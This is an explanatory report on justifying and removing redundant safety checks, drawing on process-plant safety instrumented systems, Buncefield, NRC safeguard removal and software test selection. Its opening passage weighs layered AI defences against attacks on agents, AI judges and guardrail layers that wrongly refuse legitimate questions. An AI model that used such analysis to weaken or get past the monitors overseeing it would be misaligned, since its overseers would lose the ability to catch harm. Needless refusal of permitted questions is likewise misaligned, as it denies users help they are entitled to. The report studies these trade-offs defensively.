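The rule compares removing Y with keeping it unchanged, but the operator usually has other choices. For example, if the riskiest 5% of actions include 8 of Y's 9 unique catches and a quarter of its false alarms, running Y only on those actions would lose one unique catch and avoid three quarters of the false alarms.

| Option | Monthly cost | Harms prevented | Cost per harm prevented |
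|---|---|---|---|
| Keep Y on every action | $90,000 | 9 | $10,000 |
| Run Y on a random tenth | $9,000 | 0.9 | $10,000 |
| Run Y on the riskiest 5% | $20,500 | 8 | $2,600 |
| Repair Y to halve its false alarms | $50,000 | 9 | $5,600 |

If each harm costs $5,000, keeping Y on every action loses $45,000 a month. Running it on only the riskiest 5% of actions gains $19,500, so removing it altogether would be a mistake. Extending Y to the other 95% would cost another $69,500 and prevent one more harm.

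Random sampling saves money but prevents no more harm for the money than full checking does. Its main use is to provide information. Checking a tenth of the traffic would still yield about 11 unique catches a year, and the operator could take a sudden rise as a sign that conditions had changed.

**Checking only risky cases** requires a way to identify them, and that step is itself a check that can fail. *Medical error in neonatal units*, a survey of 89 Italian units, found that units that double-checked only high-alert drugs during preparation had six times the odds of reporting frequent errors compared with units that double-checked every drug. Partial checking may not have caused the errors, since units with no double check did not differ significantly from those that checked everything. Units that already had more errors, or reported them better, may have been more likely to adopt selective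 checks.

**Repair** makes sense when the check can detect danger but a fault elsewhere prevents the system from benefiting from it. In the four-defence stack, Chen and colleagues changed one handoff so that later defences still received information about where cleaned text had come from. Completion of harmless tasks rose from 5% to 35%, and still no attacks succeeded in the standard tests. Another repair is to require more than one warning before a refusal. *CivicShield* (2026), a design for government chatbots, estimates that seven layers would together refuse 7.8% of legitimate questions if each could refuse alone, but less than 3% if a single warning only raised a risk score. Nobody has measured either figure in use, and requiring more than one warning may let through an attack that only one layer detects.

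A check is worth replacing when it uses a lot of compute and misses the same cases as its partner, as the second AI judge did in Yang's main tests. Replacing that judge with fixed rules left far fewer misses and removed the need for a second model call. With the two light defences that Chen and colleagues tested, restricting the agent's tools and marking untrusted text, the agent used 40% fewer tokens than with no defence and completed almost as many harmless tasks.

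## How process plants justify and remove rarely used safety functions

Chemical plants, refineries and fuel depots contain many safety checks that their designers expect to act less than once a year. Years without action are normal for these checks and are not evidence against keeping them. Engineers therefore justify each check by the hazard it guards against and the chance that it would work when needed. They also follow detailed rules for changing, temporarily disabling or removing it.

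### Sensors, logic and valves

A safety instrumented system is equipment that automatically brings a process to a safe state when something goes wrong. A sensor measures a quantity such as the level in a tank, a logic unit determines whether the reading is dangerous, and a final element, often a valve, acts if it is. Each task the system performs, such as closing the inlet before a tank overflows, is called a safety function. The main international standard, IEC 61511, covers all three parts because a stuck valve can make the function fail even when the sensor works.

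Engineers rate a function by its probability of failure on demand, which is the miss rate of the whole chain. The standard sorts functions into four safety integrity levels, or SILs:

| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 times |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 times |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 times |
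| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 times |

These figures apply to low-demand functions, those with at most one demand a year. Engineers count demands on each function separately, so they count a demand on a last-line function only when everything before it has failed.

### Layers of protection analysis

Engineers often choose the level using layers of protection analysis. They estimate how often something starts to go wrong, multiply that by the failure probability of each independent layer already in place, and compare the result with the accident frequency they are willing to tolerate. If the result is higher, the new function must be reliable enough to bring it down to that frequency.

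Suppose the level gauge on a fuel tank fails once in ten years. An alarm then warns the staff, who fail to respond one time in ten. The company will tolerate one serious overflow in 10,000 years. An automatic shutdown with failure probability p must satisfy

0.1 × 0.1 × p ≤ 0.0001

so p can be at most 0.01, which is SIL 2. This shutdown faces a demand about once a century, and the chance that it has nothing to do for 20 years is e^(−0.2), or 82%. An operator who removed it after 20 quiet years would raise the expected frequency of overflows from one in 10,000 years to one in 100.

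The calculation is wrong if the alarm takes its reading from the gauge. A stuck gauge then disables the alarm too, so there is a demand on the shutdown every ten years and p must be 0.001 or less. Hauge and Lundteigen (2008), in *Guidelines for follow-up of Safety Instrumented Systems (SIS) in the operating phase*, report that this kind of analysis tends to give somewhat lower requirements than the Norwegian oil industry's standard ones, because it takes credit for other layers. They add that this credit is valid only while those layers stay independent and perform as the analysis assumed. If a plant removes one layer, it has to recalculate what the others must achieve.

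### How often a dormant function fails

A dormant safety function can fail without anyone noticing, because a stuck valve looks the same as a working valve that hasn't been needed. Engineers call this a dangerous undetected failure and find it with proof tests, which deliberately trigger the function.

Let λ be the rate of these failures and τ the time between tests. If a fault occurs, it is equally likely to occur at any point in the interval, so on average it lasts for half of it. For small values of λτ,

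probability of failure on demand ≈ λτ / 2

With λ at 10⁻⁶ per hour and a test every year (8,760 hours), this gives about 4.4 × 10⁻³, which is within SIL 2.

Now add a second channel that can do the job alone. If the two fail independently, the probability that both have failed is

(λτ)² / 3 ≈ 2.6 × 10⁻⁵

The average probability that both channels fail on demand is a third higher than the square of the single-channel figure, because staff test both channels at the same time and the two then become less reliable together until the next test.

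Real channels also share causes of failure, such as a blocked pipe or a badly trained technician. The beta factor, β, is the share of a channel's failures that disable both channels at once. The formula becomes

βλτ / 2 + ((1 − β)λτ)² / 3

and with β at 5% the result is about 2.4 × 10⁻⁴.

| Arrangement | Probability of failure on demand | Improvement over one channel tested yearly |
|---|---|---|
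| One channel, tested yearly | 4.4 × 10⁻³ | |
| Two channels, no shared failures | 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 171 times |
| Two channels, 5% shared failures | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 18 times |
| Three channels, 5% shared failures | 2.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 20 times |
| One channel, tested monthly | 3.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 12 times |

The second channel helps far less than it would if the channels failed independently, but an 18-fold gain is still a strong reason to keep it. The third adds very little in this simple model, because shared failures already account for about nine-tenths of what the first two miss. A plant with three such channels therefore has a reasonable case for removing one.

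The gain from a second channel depends heavily on β, which is hard to measure because joint failures are rare. The gain would be 64-fold if β were 1%, but less than 10-fold if β were 10%.

According to the formula, testing one channel every month works almost as well as adding a second channel, but only if every test finds every fault and leaves the equipment working. At the Buncefield oil depot in England, testing left the equipment disabled.

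### Buncefield

Early on 11 December 2005, petrol overflowed from Tank 912 at Buncefield and formed a cloud of vapour about 360 metres across. The cloud exploded, injuring more than 40 people, and the fire burned for five days. *Buncefield*, the official investigation report by the Competent Authority (Britain's safety and environmental regulators), traces the overflow to two devices.

The tank's ordinary gauge showed the level on a screen and could trigger three alarms. A separate high-level switch was supposed to sound a final alarm and close the inlet valves. At 3:05 a.m. the gauge stuck while the tank was filling. The displayed level stayed below all three alarm points, so none of those alarms sounded. The switch did not work either, and petrol began to spill at 5:37.

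The switch had a test lever. Raising the lever simulated a full tank, and the horizontal position was for normal use. The lower position was for tanks that needed a low-level warning, and on Tank 912 it disabled the switch. A padlock should have held the lever horizontal, but the contractor's staff apparently thought it was there to prevent tampering, and they installed the switch without it. After a test, the lever could be left in the lower position or drop into it.

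Testing more often would not have made this switch more reliable, because each test was another chance to disable it. The tester also has to confirm that the equipment works after the test. IEC 61511 already gave "as-found" and "as-left" conditions as examples of what test records should include.

The gauge was also in poor condition, having stuck 14 times since the tank returned to service on 31 August, a rate of about 50 times a year. The gauge in the earlier calculation failed once in ten years. A stuck gauge would not always have caused an overflow, but an analysis that assumed a reliable gauge would have badly underestimated how often the tank might need its switch. Supervisors often freed the gauge by raising it and letting it settle. They did not enter the faults in the defect log, and the operations manager did not know how frequent they were.

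Supervisors also routinely relied on the alarms to control filling. When storage space was short, they sometimes let the level rise past the highest of the three alarms, which used up protection the designers had meant to keep in reserve.

The Competent Authority found that the depot relied more on the switch because the gauge was unreliable, and more on the gauge because the switch was often inoperable. Managers never examined the two devices together.

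Staff at the depot knew by the first week of April 2004 that the old switch on Tank 912 did not work, but they kept using the tank and did not get a new switch until 1 July. The depot also used Tank 911, which was very busy, without a working switch for at least nine months. Even if no tank had overflowed during these periods, that would have been weak evidence that the switches were unnecessary.

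The control screen also displayed an emergency stop button that nobody had ever connected. Several supervisors did not know this, and the contractor had never tested the button.

### What IEC 61511 requires before a change

The depot's own safety report called for a review before anyone replaced critical equipment, but nobody carried one out when the contractor fitted the new switch. IEC 61511 has required such a review since its first edition in 2003, which the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional safety* (2009) reproduces. Before changing a safety instrumented system, a plant has to:

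1. Describe the change, the reason for it and the hazards it may affect.
2. Analyse its impact on safety.
3. Return to the earliest affected stage of the design if the change affects safety. This may mean redoing the hazard analysis.
4. Obtain authorisation before work starts.
5. Test that the change works and has not harmed the parts that stayed the same.

To decommission a system, the plant must also update its hazard and risk assessment and consider the effect on neighbouring units and shared services. Any functions the plant still needs must keep working during the removal.

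The second edition, which replaced the first in 2016, added a requirement for management of change and more detailed rules for assessments, according to the foreword to IEC's *Functional safety* (2017). IEC (2026) still lists that edition, with a 2017 amendment, in its current series.

| Subject | Edition 1 (2003) | Edition 2 (2016, amended 2017) |
|---|---|---|
| Bypasses | Procedures must specify extra protection during a bypass | Operation may continue only if a hazard analysis finds the compensating measures adequate |
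| Demand rates | Plants must keep records of demand rates and analyse the causes of demands | Plants must also have procedures for collecting the data and monitor the rate for each function |
| Changes | Impact analysis and authorisation | Also a functional safety assessment that considers the impact analysis |
| Older systems | No separate rule | Plants must evaluate whether existing systems are still adequate |

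A plant has to carry out a functional safety assessment before a change or decommissioning, as the engineer Angela Summers explains in Chemical Processing's *Does Your Existing SIS Get the Job Done?* (2018). The assessment is a detailed review of whether the system provides the protection that the plant claims for it. The rule for older systems corrects the belief that "grandfathering" meant doing nothing about equipment installed under earlier rules, which many people held according to IEC's explanation of the revisions, *Functional safety* (2020).

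An operator cannot justify removing a safety function under IEC 61511 just by showing that it has not acted. That history can affect the estimated demand rate, but the hazard analysis must also cover how severe the accident would be and what else would prevent it.

### Bypasses are temporary removals

Plants often bypass a safety function to test or repair it without stopping production. During the bypass, the function's probability of failure on demand is 1.

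Hidden faults make the single channel in the earlier example, tested yearly, unavailable for an average of about 38 hours a year. The limit for SIL 2 corresponds to about 88 hours. If the plant also runs with the function bypassed for more than about 50 hours in a year, the function no longer achieves SIL 2.

An annual average also understates the risk during the bypass. If nothing else takes the function's place, the risk from that hazard is about 230 times its usual level until someone restores it. Roche and Summers warn in *The SIS Just Broke! What Now?* that this peak can exceed the company's risk limits. They consider it safest to shut the process down after a detected failure and to test the equipment while the process is stopped.

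If the plant keeps running, it needs compensating measures. For a tank, these might be a lower filling limit and a person who measures the level independently and can close the valve. Elliott's *A bypass by any name is risky* quotes the second edition's requirements that operators know what to do before and during the bypass, what to do before removing it, and how long it may last. Elliott works for Schneider Electric, which sells software for managing bypasses, but the requirements come from the standard.

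Bypass rules are difficult to follow in practice, and a bypass left in place past its time limit effectively removes the safety function without approval. Deshpande, a process safety engineer at Total, attributes the difficulty to a lack of readily available safety information, low awareness among operators and a culture that puts production first.

### What operating experience can change

Experience can be a valid reason to change the figures in the analysis, including the demand rate, the failure rate and the time between tests. It may show that a safety function needs improving, or that it needs less attention than the designers thought.

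Grone (2019), in *Requirements for IEC 61511 best practice compliance*, describes a heater at a small refinery with a safety function that shut it down if fuel gas pressure fell too low. The designers expected a demand about once in 30 years and chose SIL 1. Budget cuts later reduced gas filter maintenance from quarterly to yearly. The gas was dirty, the filter clogged, and the heater tripped five times in five years. The plant had tested the safety equipment regularly and had not changed its design, but a new calculation using one demand a year raised the requirement to SIL 3.

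Five demands in five years disproved the original assumption of one in 30 years, because at that rate the chance of seeing at least five would be about one in a million. Confirming such a low rate is much harder. By the rule of three, it would take about 90 years without a demand to show with 95% confidence that the rate was no higher. A few years of records can therefore show that a function is under-designed, but rarely that it is unnecessary.

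Instead of installing better safety equipment, the plant could clean the filter more often and check whether the demand rate fell. This is why the standard calls for data on the cause of each demand as well as the number of demands.

Failure rates are easier to update because a plant may have many similar devices. Suppose it has tested 200 similar valves every year for five years, which gives 8.76 million hours of valve operation. At the assumed rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour, the tests should have found about nine dangerous failures, but they found two. The upper 95% limit on the rate is then about 0.72 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. Testing every two years would give a probability of failure on demand of at most about 6.3 × 10⁻³. This is higher than the 4.4 × 10⁻³ in the original design but still within the SIL 2 limit, if the valve accounts for nearly all of the function's failures. The plant could reasonably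 propose the longer interval, provided that its tests find the faults and the valves work in similar conditions.

The test data don't show whether the plant needs the valves. According to Hauge and Lundteigen, staff can often correct poor performance with better procedures, more frequent tests or training, but changing what a function must do, or how reliably it must do it, requires returning to an earlier stage such as the hazard analysis.

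### When a function may go

The clearest reason to remove a safety function is that its hazard no longer exists. Emerson's *SIS 303* (2005), a training course from a maker of control systems, describes two such cases. If a plant closes the process, it can remove the whole safety system. If it changes the process, for example by switching to a less hazardous additive or eliminating a reaction that gives off heat, it can remove the functions that guarded against the old hazard, after confirming that the remaining ones do not depend on them.

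A plant can also justify removal if the hazard remains but other layers are enough. Suppose the owner of the tank in the earlier example installs a new shutdown with its own sensor, logic and valve, and a failure probability of 0.0001. Even without counting the alarm, the tank would be expected to overflow once in 100,000 years, so the old shutdown would no longer be needed to meet the target. But removing it would reduce the margin, and calculating accident frequency alone does not show whether that loss is acceptable. Nuclear regulators consider defence in depth separately for this reason.

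Once the plant has approval, it should remove the function completely. Emerson's course warns against leaving unused software in place in case someone needs it later, because it complicates audits and can interfere with the remaining functions. The course also advises against replacing a removed sensor's input with a fixed value. Engineers should rebuild the logic without that input, then retest every remaining function the work could have affected.

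The switch on Tank 912 at Buncefield had a lower lever position that served no purpose there, and the Competent Authority described the risk it created as unnecessary. After the explosion, the manufacturer added a pin that stops the lever from dropping below the horizontal.

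## How nuclear regulators approve the removal of a safeguard

Every US nuclear plant must meet a set of regulations, licence conditions and commitments called its licensing basis. An owner who wants to remove a required safeguard, or test it less often, usually needs approval from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Since 1998, owners have been able to support such requests with a calculation of the added risk. The NRC's current guidance is Regulatory Guide 1.174, *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018). Owners may use another method if they show that it suits the decision.

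The NRC chose to allow only small increases in risk, because the calculations are uncertain and new safety problems keep appearing even in a mature industry. It had considered a more lenient policy that would have let owners drop any measure not needed for "adequate protection", the level of safety that plants must provide whatever the cost, if the measure did little to reduce risk or was not worth its cost.

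### Five principles

A proposed change has to satisfy all five of the guide's principles:

1. It meets current regulations, unless the owner is explicitly asking for an exemption.
2. It is consistent with defence in depth.
3. It keeps sufficient safety margins. A safety margin here is the gap between what an accident would demand of the equipment and what the equipment can withstand, not the number of spare checks.
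4. Any increase in risk is small and consistent with the NRC's safety goals.
5. The owner monitors the effects afterwards.

The risk calculation mainly addresses the fourth principle. An owner who shows that removing a backup pump adds almost no risk still has to satisfy the other four.

### Why the requirement exists

Before calculating anything, the owner lists the equipment, procedures and activities that the change would affect, and considers why each requirement was originally imposed. This can reveal a purpose missing from both the operating record and the risk model. Suppose the NRC required a backup pump in case the main pump broke or lost power in a fire. If the owner's model covers breakdowns but not fires, the backup pump will look less useful than it is.

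The NRC also expects owners to use the same analysis to look for requirements that should be stricter. Otherwise an owner could search only for safeguards to remove, and the model errors most likely to lead to a removal request would be those that made a safeguard look unimportant.

### Seven considerations for defence in depth

| Consideration | What the owner has to show |
|---|---|
| Balance among the layers | No layer becomes much less effective, from preventing upsets to protecting the public after a release |
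| Equipment before procedures | The plant does not rely too heavily on inspections, training or manual actions to make up for weaker equipment |
| Redundancy, independence and diversity | These still suit how often the system has to act and how bad its failure would be, allowing for uncertainty |
| Common-cause failures | The change adds no undefended shared cause and weakens no existing defence against one |
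| Barriers to radioactive material | The fuel cladding, cooling system and containment building remain effective and do not come to depend on one another |
| Human error | Staff do not face new critical actions that they cannot perform reliably, and existing errors do not become much more likely |
| Design criteria | The plant still meets the intent of its original design rules |

These considerations can expose a masked deletion, which may barely change the calculated risk but clearly reduces redundancy. The owner must then argue that the remaining protection is enough, given the severity of the accident and the uncertainty in the calculation.

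The owner can use risk results to support the case that the layers remain balanced, but cannot rely on them alone. Risk models include some common-cause failures, but the owner must also study the design to look for others.

This part of the guide sets no thresholds, so two competent reviewers could disagree about whether a reduction in redundancy is "significant". The NRC rewrote the considerations in 2018 to make their meaning more consistent, but applying them still requires judgement.

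### Limits on added risk

The numerical limits cover two outcomes, damage to the reactor core and a large early release, in which radioactive material escapes before emergency measures can protect people nearby. All the figures are frequencies per reactor per year.

| Added core damage | Added large early releases | How the NRC treats the request |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 in a million | Less than 1 in 10 million | Considers it, usually without a calculation of the plant's total risk |
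| 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million | Considers it only if the plant's total is below 1 in 10,000 for core damage and 1 in 100,000 for large early releases |
| More than 1 in 100,000 | More than 1 in a million | Does not normally consider it |

Suppose a plant's estimated rate of core damage is 4 events per 100,000 years, and removing a backup pump would add 0.3. The request falls in the middle row, and the new total of 4.3 per 100,000 years is within the limit. A plant with a total of 12 per 100,000 years could not normally make the same change.

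Confirming a rate of one in a million from experience would take about 150 times the combined operating time of all the world's power reactors to date, by the rule of three. Analysts instead estimate the rate by combining the failure rates of pumps, valves and people in a model of the plant. The NRC therefore treats the boundaries as approximate, examines requests near them more closely, and asks owners to repeat the calculation under other reasonable assumptions.

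### Why a favourable calculation is not enough

A risk calculation can be wrong because it uses inaccurate failure rates or an inaccurate model of the plant. It can also omit something, which the NRC calls completeness uncertainty. Some omissions are known, such as the effect of a plant's management on its risk, which analysts have no accepted way to calculate. Others are failures that nobody has thought of.

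A simple example shows how much an omission can matter. Suppose the model finds that removing a safeguard would add core damage once in 10 million years. But suppose there is also a 1% chance that the model omits a fault that can disable the other protections, and that in this case the removal would really add core damage once in 10,000 years. The expected increase is then

0.99 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.01 × 10⁻⁴ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁶

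per year, eleven times the calculated figure. Almost all of it comes from the 1% chance, which nobody can measure. Making the rest of the model more precise would hardly help.

The NRC expects plants to keep several layers of protection that work in different ways, since one of them may stop an accident that the analysts did not foresee. Because an unforeseen failure is always possible, this reasoning could be used to defend any safeguard. The NRC's guide therefore limits the objection to changes that would significantly weaken a layer. An owner can change how a layer works, or remove part of it, if the layer still performs its function.

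### Cumulative changes and monitoring

Small increases in risk can add up. Ten changes that each raise the expected frequency of core damage by 0.9 per million years would all fall in the first row of the table, where owners usually need not calculate the plant's total frequency. Together they would add nine per million years, close to the most that the NRC would normally consider for a single request. Owners must therefore report the effects of earlier changes that their risk model does not yet include, and any promises they made to justify those changes.

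An owner can also submit several changes as a package, in which some changes lower risk to offset others that raise it. The NRC restricts such trades. For example, an owner may not accept more risk from a fairly likely event, such as a ruptured steam generator tube, in return for less risk from an unlikely one, such as an earthquake. The package also must not create an important new combination of failures that could cause an accident.

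After the change, the owner tracks the affected equipment's performance and investigates failures. The NRC is particularly concerned about relaxing requirements for a large class of equipment at once, because a problem could develop in many places before anyone noticed. It expects owners to phase in such changes when the evidence is uncertain. Real accidents are too rare to provide much data, so owners can use tests and training exercises that resemble accident conditions.

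The effects of testing a safeguard less often are much easier to monitor than the effects of removing it. If staff test a valve every five years, the results still provide some evidence about whether five years is too long.

### Whole-containment leak tests

A containment building surrounds the reactor and holds in radioactive material after an accident. In a whole-containment leak test, staff close the building, pump in air and measure how much escapes. Separate local tests check individual valves, hatches and the points where cables pass through the wall. Until 1995, US plants did about three whole-containment tests every ten years.

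That year, Dey, Skoblar and colleagues studied the alternatives for the NRC in *Performance-Based Containment Leak-Test Program*. They found that one test every ten years would cause an "imperceptible" increase in risk and save about 83% of the remaining costs. The local tests found the vast majority of leaks. In later applications, plant owners estimated that about 3% of leaks could be found only by the whole-containment test.

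That share alone would not have justified the change, because even a few missed leaks could matter if they were dangerous. But Dey and colleagues also found that small leaks add little to the danger from a severe accident. The permitted leakage could be 10 to 100 times higher without significantly changing the estimated radiation dose to the public. Most of the danger comes from accidents that break or bypass the containment, where a small existing leak makes little difference.

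A rough calculation shows the effect of longer intervals between whole-containment tests. Suppose a plant has 100 leaks over a long period. Local tests every two years find 97 of them, after an average of one year. Only whole-containment tests can find the other three, which last on average for half the interval between those tests.

| Whole-containment tests | Average life of a leak that only they can find | Total for all 100 leaks | Increase |
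|---|---|---|---|
| Three every 10 years | 1.7 years | 102 leak-years | |
| One every 10 years | 5 years | 112 leak-years | 10% |
| One every 15 years | 7.5 years | 120 leak-years | 17% |
| None for the plant's last 40 years | 20 years | 157 leak-years | 54% |

A 10% increase in leak time is noticeable, but its effect on public risk is imperceptible because small leaks add so little to that risk. The calculation assumes that the three leaks are no larger than the rest, so it does not cover a large hole that only the whole-containment test could find.

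In September 1995 the NRC let plants with good results test their containment once every ten years. From 2001 it let individual plants extend one interval to 15 years, and in 2008 it accepted a method for making 15 years permanent. Owners who use this method must inspect the containment visually between tests. They must also meet the usual risk limits and show that the chance of the containment failing after core damage rises by no more than 1.5 percentage points. This last limit protects the containment itself, because a plant where core damage is very rare could otherwise let it deteriorate with little effect on total risk.

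The NRC had good reasons to make the test less frequent rather than abolish it. Most of the savings came from the first reduction, so going on to abolish the test would have saved much less. The test is also the only one that pressurizes the whole building, including places where nobody expected a leak. In 2009, a visual inspection at the Beaver Valley plant in Pennsylvania found that the steel liner had rusted through because a piece of wood had been left in the concrete during construction. A local test of valves and hatches would not have found the hole. The discovery also supports the decision to require visual inspections between tests.

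Continuous monitoring was another possible replacement for the whole-containment test. Dey and colleagues found that it could detect some leaks within a day to several weeks but could not fully replace the test. They also found that its effect on risk was too small to justify requiring it, thus using the same standard for adding a safeguard as for relaxing one.

This is a sound way to relax a redundant check. The researchers had years of test results, knew roughly how many leaks only this test would find, and estimated how much harm those leaks would do. The main drawback is that longer intervals slow the collection of evidence. About 95 US reactors once underwent around 28 whole-containment tests a year, but at one test every 15 years they undergo about six. If ageing containments developed more hidden leaks, the industry would take much longer to notice.

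### Hydrogen recombiners

When reactor fuel overheats, its metal cladding reacts with steam and produces hydrogen, which can burn or explode. A recombiner removes hydrogen by combining it with oxygen to make water. The NRC required many plants to have recombiners in case a pipe broke and the reactor lost coolant. The designers assumed that in such an accident emergency cooling would work and most of the cladding would survive, so hydrogen would build up slowly over days, mostly because radiation splits water.

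If emergency cooling failed, the core could melt and produce far more hydrogen within hours. A typical recombiner processed about 100 cubic feet of gas a minute, while a large containment holds more than two million cubic feet, so it would need about two weeks to process that volume once. At Three Mile Island in 1979, hydrogen burned inside the containment about ten hours after the accident began. The building withstood the pressure, but a recombiner could not have removed the gas in time.

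In September 2003 the NRC dropped the requirement for hydrogen recombiners. It had concluded that the slow build-up of hydrogen contributed little to risk and that recombiners were ineffective against the accidents that could threaten a containment. It kept other controls for those accidents, and these controls varied by type of containment.

| Containment | Main protection against hydrogen after 2003 |
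|---|---|
| Small boiling-water types (Mark I and Mark II) | Nitrogen replaces the air, so there is too little oxygen for hydrogen to burn |
| Mark III and ice-condenser types | Igniters burn the hydrogen before it reaches a dangerous concentration |
| Large dry types | The building's size and strength |

The NRC also kept its requirements for monitoring hydrogen and for mixing the air so that hydrogen would not collect in one place. It did relax the standards for the monitors.

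Recombiners could do their assigned job, but that job prevented little harm, and they were too slow for the dangerous cases. A better recombiner of the same kind would have had the same problem, so the case for removal did not depend on how rarely recombiners had operated. The NRC had also identified the controls that would handle the dangerous cases, which supported the decision much more strongly than a finding that the recombiners had never made a difference.

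### Fukushima and the later review

In March 2011, hydrogen explosions wrecked three reactor buildings at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. Critics of the NRC pointed out that it had removed a hydrogen safeguard eight years earlier. In October 2011, the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, petitioned the NRC to require systems that could control all the hydrogen a severe accident might produce, and to tighten the rules for hydrogen monitors.

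The hydrogen explosions at Fukushima were weak evidence against removing recombiners. The damaged reactors had Mark I containments filled with nitrogen, and the hydrogen exploded after it escaped into the surrounding buildings, which contained air. A recombiner removes hydrogen by combining it with oxygen, so it would have had little effect inside the nitrogen-filled containment. The kind that American plants had removed also needed electricity, which Fukushima had lost.

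The critics had a better case against the protection that remained. Nitrogen prevents an explosion inside the containment but does not stop hydrogen from leaking out. Igniters need electricity, so they could fail in a long power cut. The NRC knew about the igniter problem before Fukushima and was already addressing it separately.

In 2012 the NRC ordered plants to prepare for a long loss of power, including by planning how to keep the igniters running. It also ordered plants with Mark I and Mark II containments to install reliable vents, and in 2013 it required the vents to work during a severe accident. In 2016 it ended its review of hydrogen control without restoring the recombiners or adding further requirements. It concluded that the new orders had dealt with the more vulnerable containments, and that adding hydrogen controls to large dry containments would not substantially improve safety.

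The decision to remove recombiners therefore still looks sound, but the 2003 rule left gaps in the wider protection against hydrogen. An operator who removes a check because it handles only minor cases is relying on other checks for the serious ones. Showing that the old check was inadequate is not enough to justify removing it. The operator also needs to show that the other checks work in the conditions a serious case would bring, such as a loss of power, and to trace the danger beyond the part of the system that the removed check protected.

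### US rules in late 2026

The NRC is revising most of its regulations. President Trump ordered the revision in May 2025 in Executive Order 14300, which calls for faster licensing and for safety assessments that focus on "credible, realistic risks".

In June 2026 the NRC issued Regulatory Guide 1.261, *Guidance for Technology-Inclusive Risk-Informed Change Evaluation*, which is based on an industry method for evaluating plant changes. The NRC developed the guide as part of its preparations for reactors not cooled by ordinary water, according to its *Regulatory Analysis Draft Regulatory Guide DG-1439*. The guide does not replace Guide 1.174, which covers changes that need NRC approval at light-water reactors, the type used in all US commercial plants today.

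A larger change could come from a rule that the NRC proposed in July, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*. Under the present rules, owners can make some changes without asking the NRC if they meet several tests. Two of these tests rule out changes that would "more than minimally" increase the likelihood of accidents or equipment malfunctions. The proposal would let owners use calculated risk figures to show that they meet these two tests, and propose their own risk-based standards in place of many detailed requirements. The NRC estimates that the whole package would save itself and the industry $1.86 billion, before discounting future savings.

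Using clear figures could make these decisions more consistent than arguing about what counts as minimal. But Guide 1.174 does not cover changes that owners can approve themselves, so owners would not automatically have to apply its seven considerations alongside the calculation. An owner could conclude that removing a backup adds negligible risk without an NRC reviewer asking what the calculation had left out. How serious this would be depends on the limits and conditions in the final rule.

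A second proposal, in September, would relax earthquake design requirements according to risk and reduce routine reporting, among other changes. The main provisions listed in *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) do not cover leak tests or hydrogen control. The July proposal was not yet final in late October, when the NRC completed its first major change to reactor rules under the order. That rule lets applicants use test data from government reactor projects, according to *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d* (gHale, 2026).

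In November, a coalition of state attorneys general objected to the plan to reduce reporting, warning that plants could make many changes to their operations without oversight and leave significant events unreported (Illinois Attorney General, *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Trump Administration*, 2026). This concern applies to the removal of safeguards because, if owners rely more on calculations to justify changes, the NRC will need more evidence about how the plants perform afterwards. Some of that evidence comes from reports of non-emergency events.

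The NRC is also narrowing the work of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which warned in 2000 against judging equipment one part at a time. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) reports that, under a rule announced on 12 November, the committee will concentrate on new designs, emerging safety issues and other matters where the NRC considers the committee's expertise most useful. This could free the committee from routine reviews, but it could also mean that fewer independent experts examine a series of small, familiar-looking changes whose combined effect is large.

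## How software teams and AI developers retire tests, monitors and guardrails

A software company can skip a test thousands of times a day without asking anyone, whereas a nuclear plant owner needs a regulator's approval to test a reactor's containment building less often.

Software tests run part of a program and compare the result with the expected one. Large companies run them automatically whenever a programmer submits a change, and most tests almost never fail. In one month's sample, Google found that only 1.23% of its tests caught a breakage, and that 96% of changes didn't alter any test's result. When a test did go from passing to failing, 84% of the time it was because the test was "flaky", meaning it can pass or fail on the same code.

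The tests still use a lot of computing power. *Taming Google-Scale Continuous Testing* (Memon, Nickell and colleagues, 2017) reports that even with enormous resources, Google could no longer test every change individually.

### Microsoft's cost model

Herzig, Greiler and colleagues (2015), in *The Art of Testing Less without Sacrificing Quality*, describe a system called THEO that compares the cost of running a test with the cost of skipping it:

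- cost of running = machine time + (chance of a false alarm × cost of inspecting it)
- cost of skipping = chance of finding a defect × cost per engineer-hour × hours of delay × engineers affected

At Microsoft, machine time cost $0.03 a minute, an inspection cost $9.60, and a hidden defect cost $4.20 per affected engineer per hour. Suppose a ten-minute test gives a false alarm on 4% of runs, and a missed defect would affect 50 engineers for 20 hours. Each run costs an average of about $0.68 in machine time and false-alarm inspections. A missed defect would cost $4,200, so the test pays for itself if it finds at least one defect in about 6,100 runs.

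THEO estimates that chance from the test's history. If the test has never found a defect, the estimate is zero, so skipping it appears to cost nothing, and THEO will skip it after as few as 50 runs. By the rule of three, a test that found no defects in 50 runs could still find one in up to about 6% of runs. At that rate, each skip in the example would cost about $250.

A second rule limits the damage from this mistake. Programmers on Windows and Dynamics, Microsoft's business software, work on separate copies of the code, which they merge in stages into a main version. THEO can skip a test at an early stage only if that test will run on the same change at a later stage. Office has a single shared copy, so THEO runs every test there at least once every three days.

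Herzig and colleagues simulated THEO on more than 37 million past test runs:

| | Windows | Office | Dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period simulated | 11 months | 3 months | 12 months |
| Test runs skipped | 40.6% | 34.9% | 50.4% |
| False alarms avoided | 33.0% | 21.1% | 32.5% |
| Defects found later than before | 0.2% | 8.7% | 13.4% |
| Cost of finding them later | $12,000 | $75,000 | $310,000 |
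| Net saving | $1.62 million | $0.11 million | $2.05 million |

Nearly all of the Windows saving came from machine time, while most of the Dynamics saving came from engineers not having to inspect false alarms. No Windows defect reached the main version undetected. The simulation could not show how programmers would have behaved with fewer tests.

THEO can also bring back tests it has been skipping. Midway through the Windows period, the share of test runs it skipped fell from nearly 55% to 40%. Herzig and colleagues attribute such swings to changes in code quality. More failures raise the estimated value of testing, so THEO skips fewer runs.

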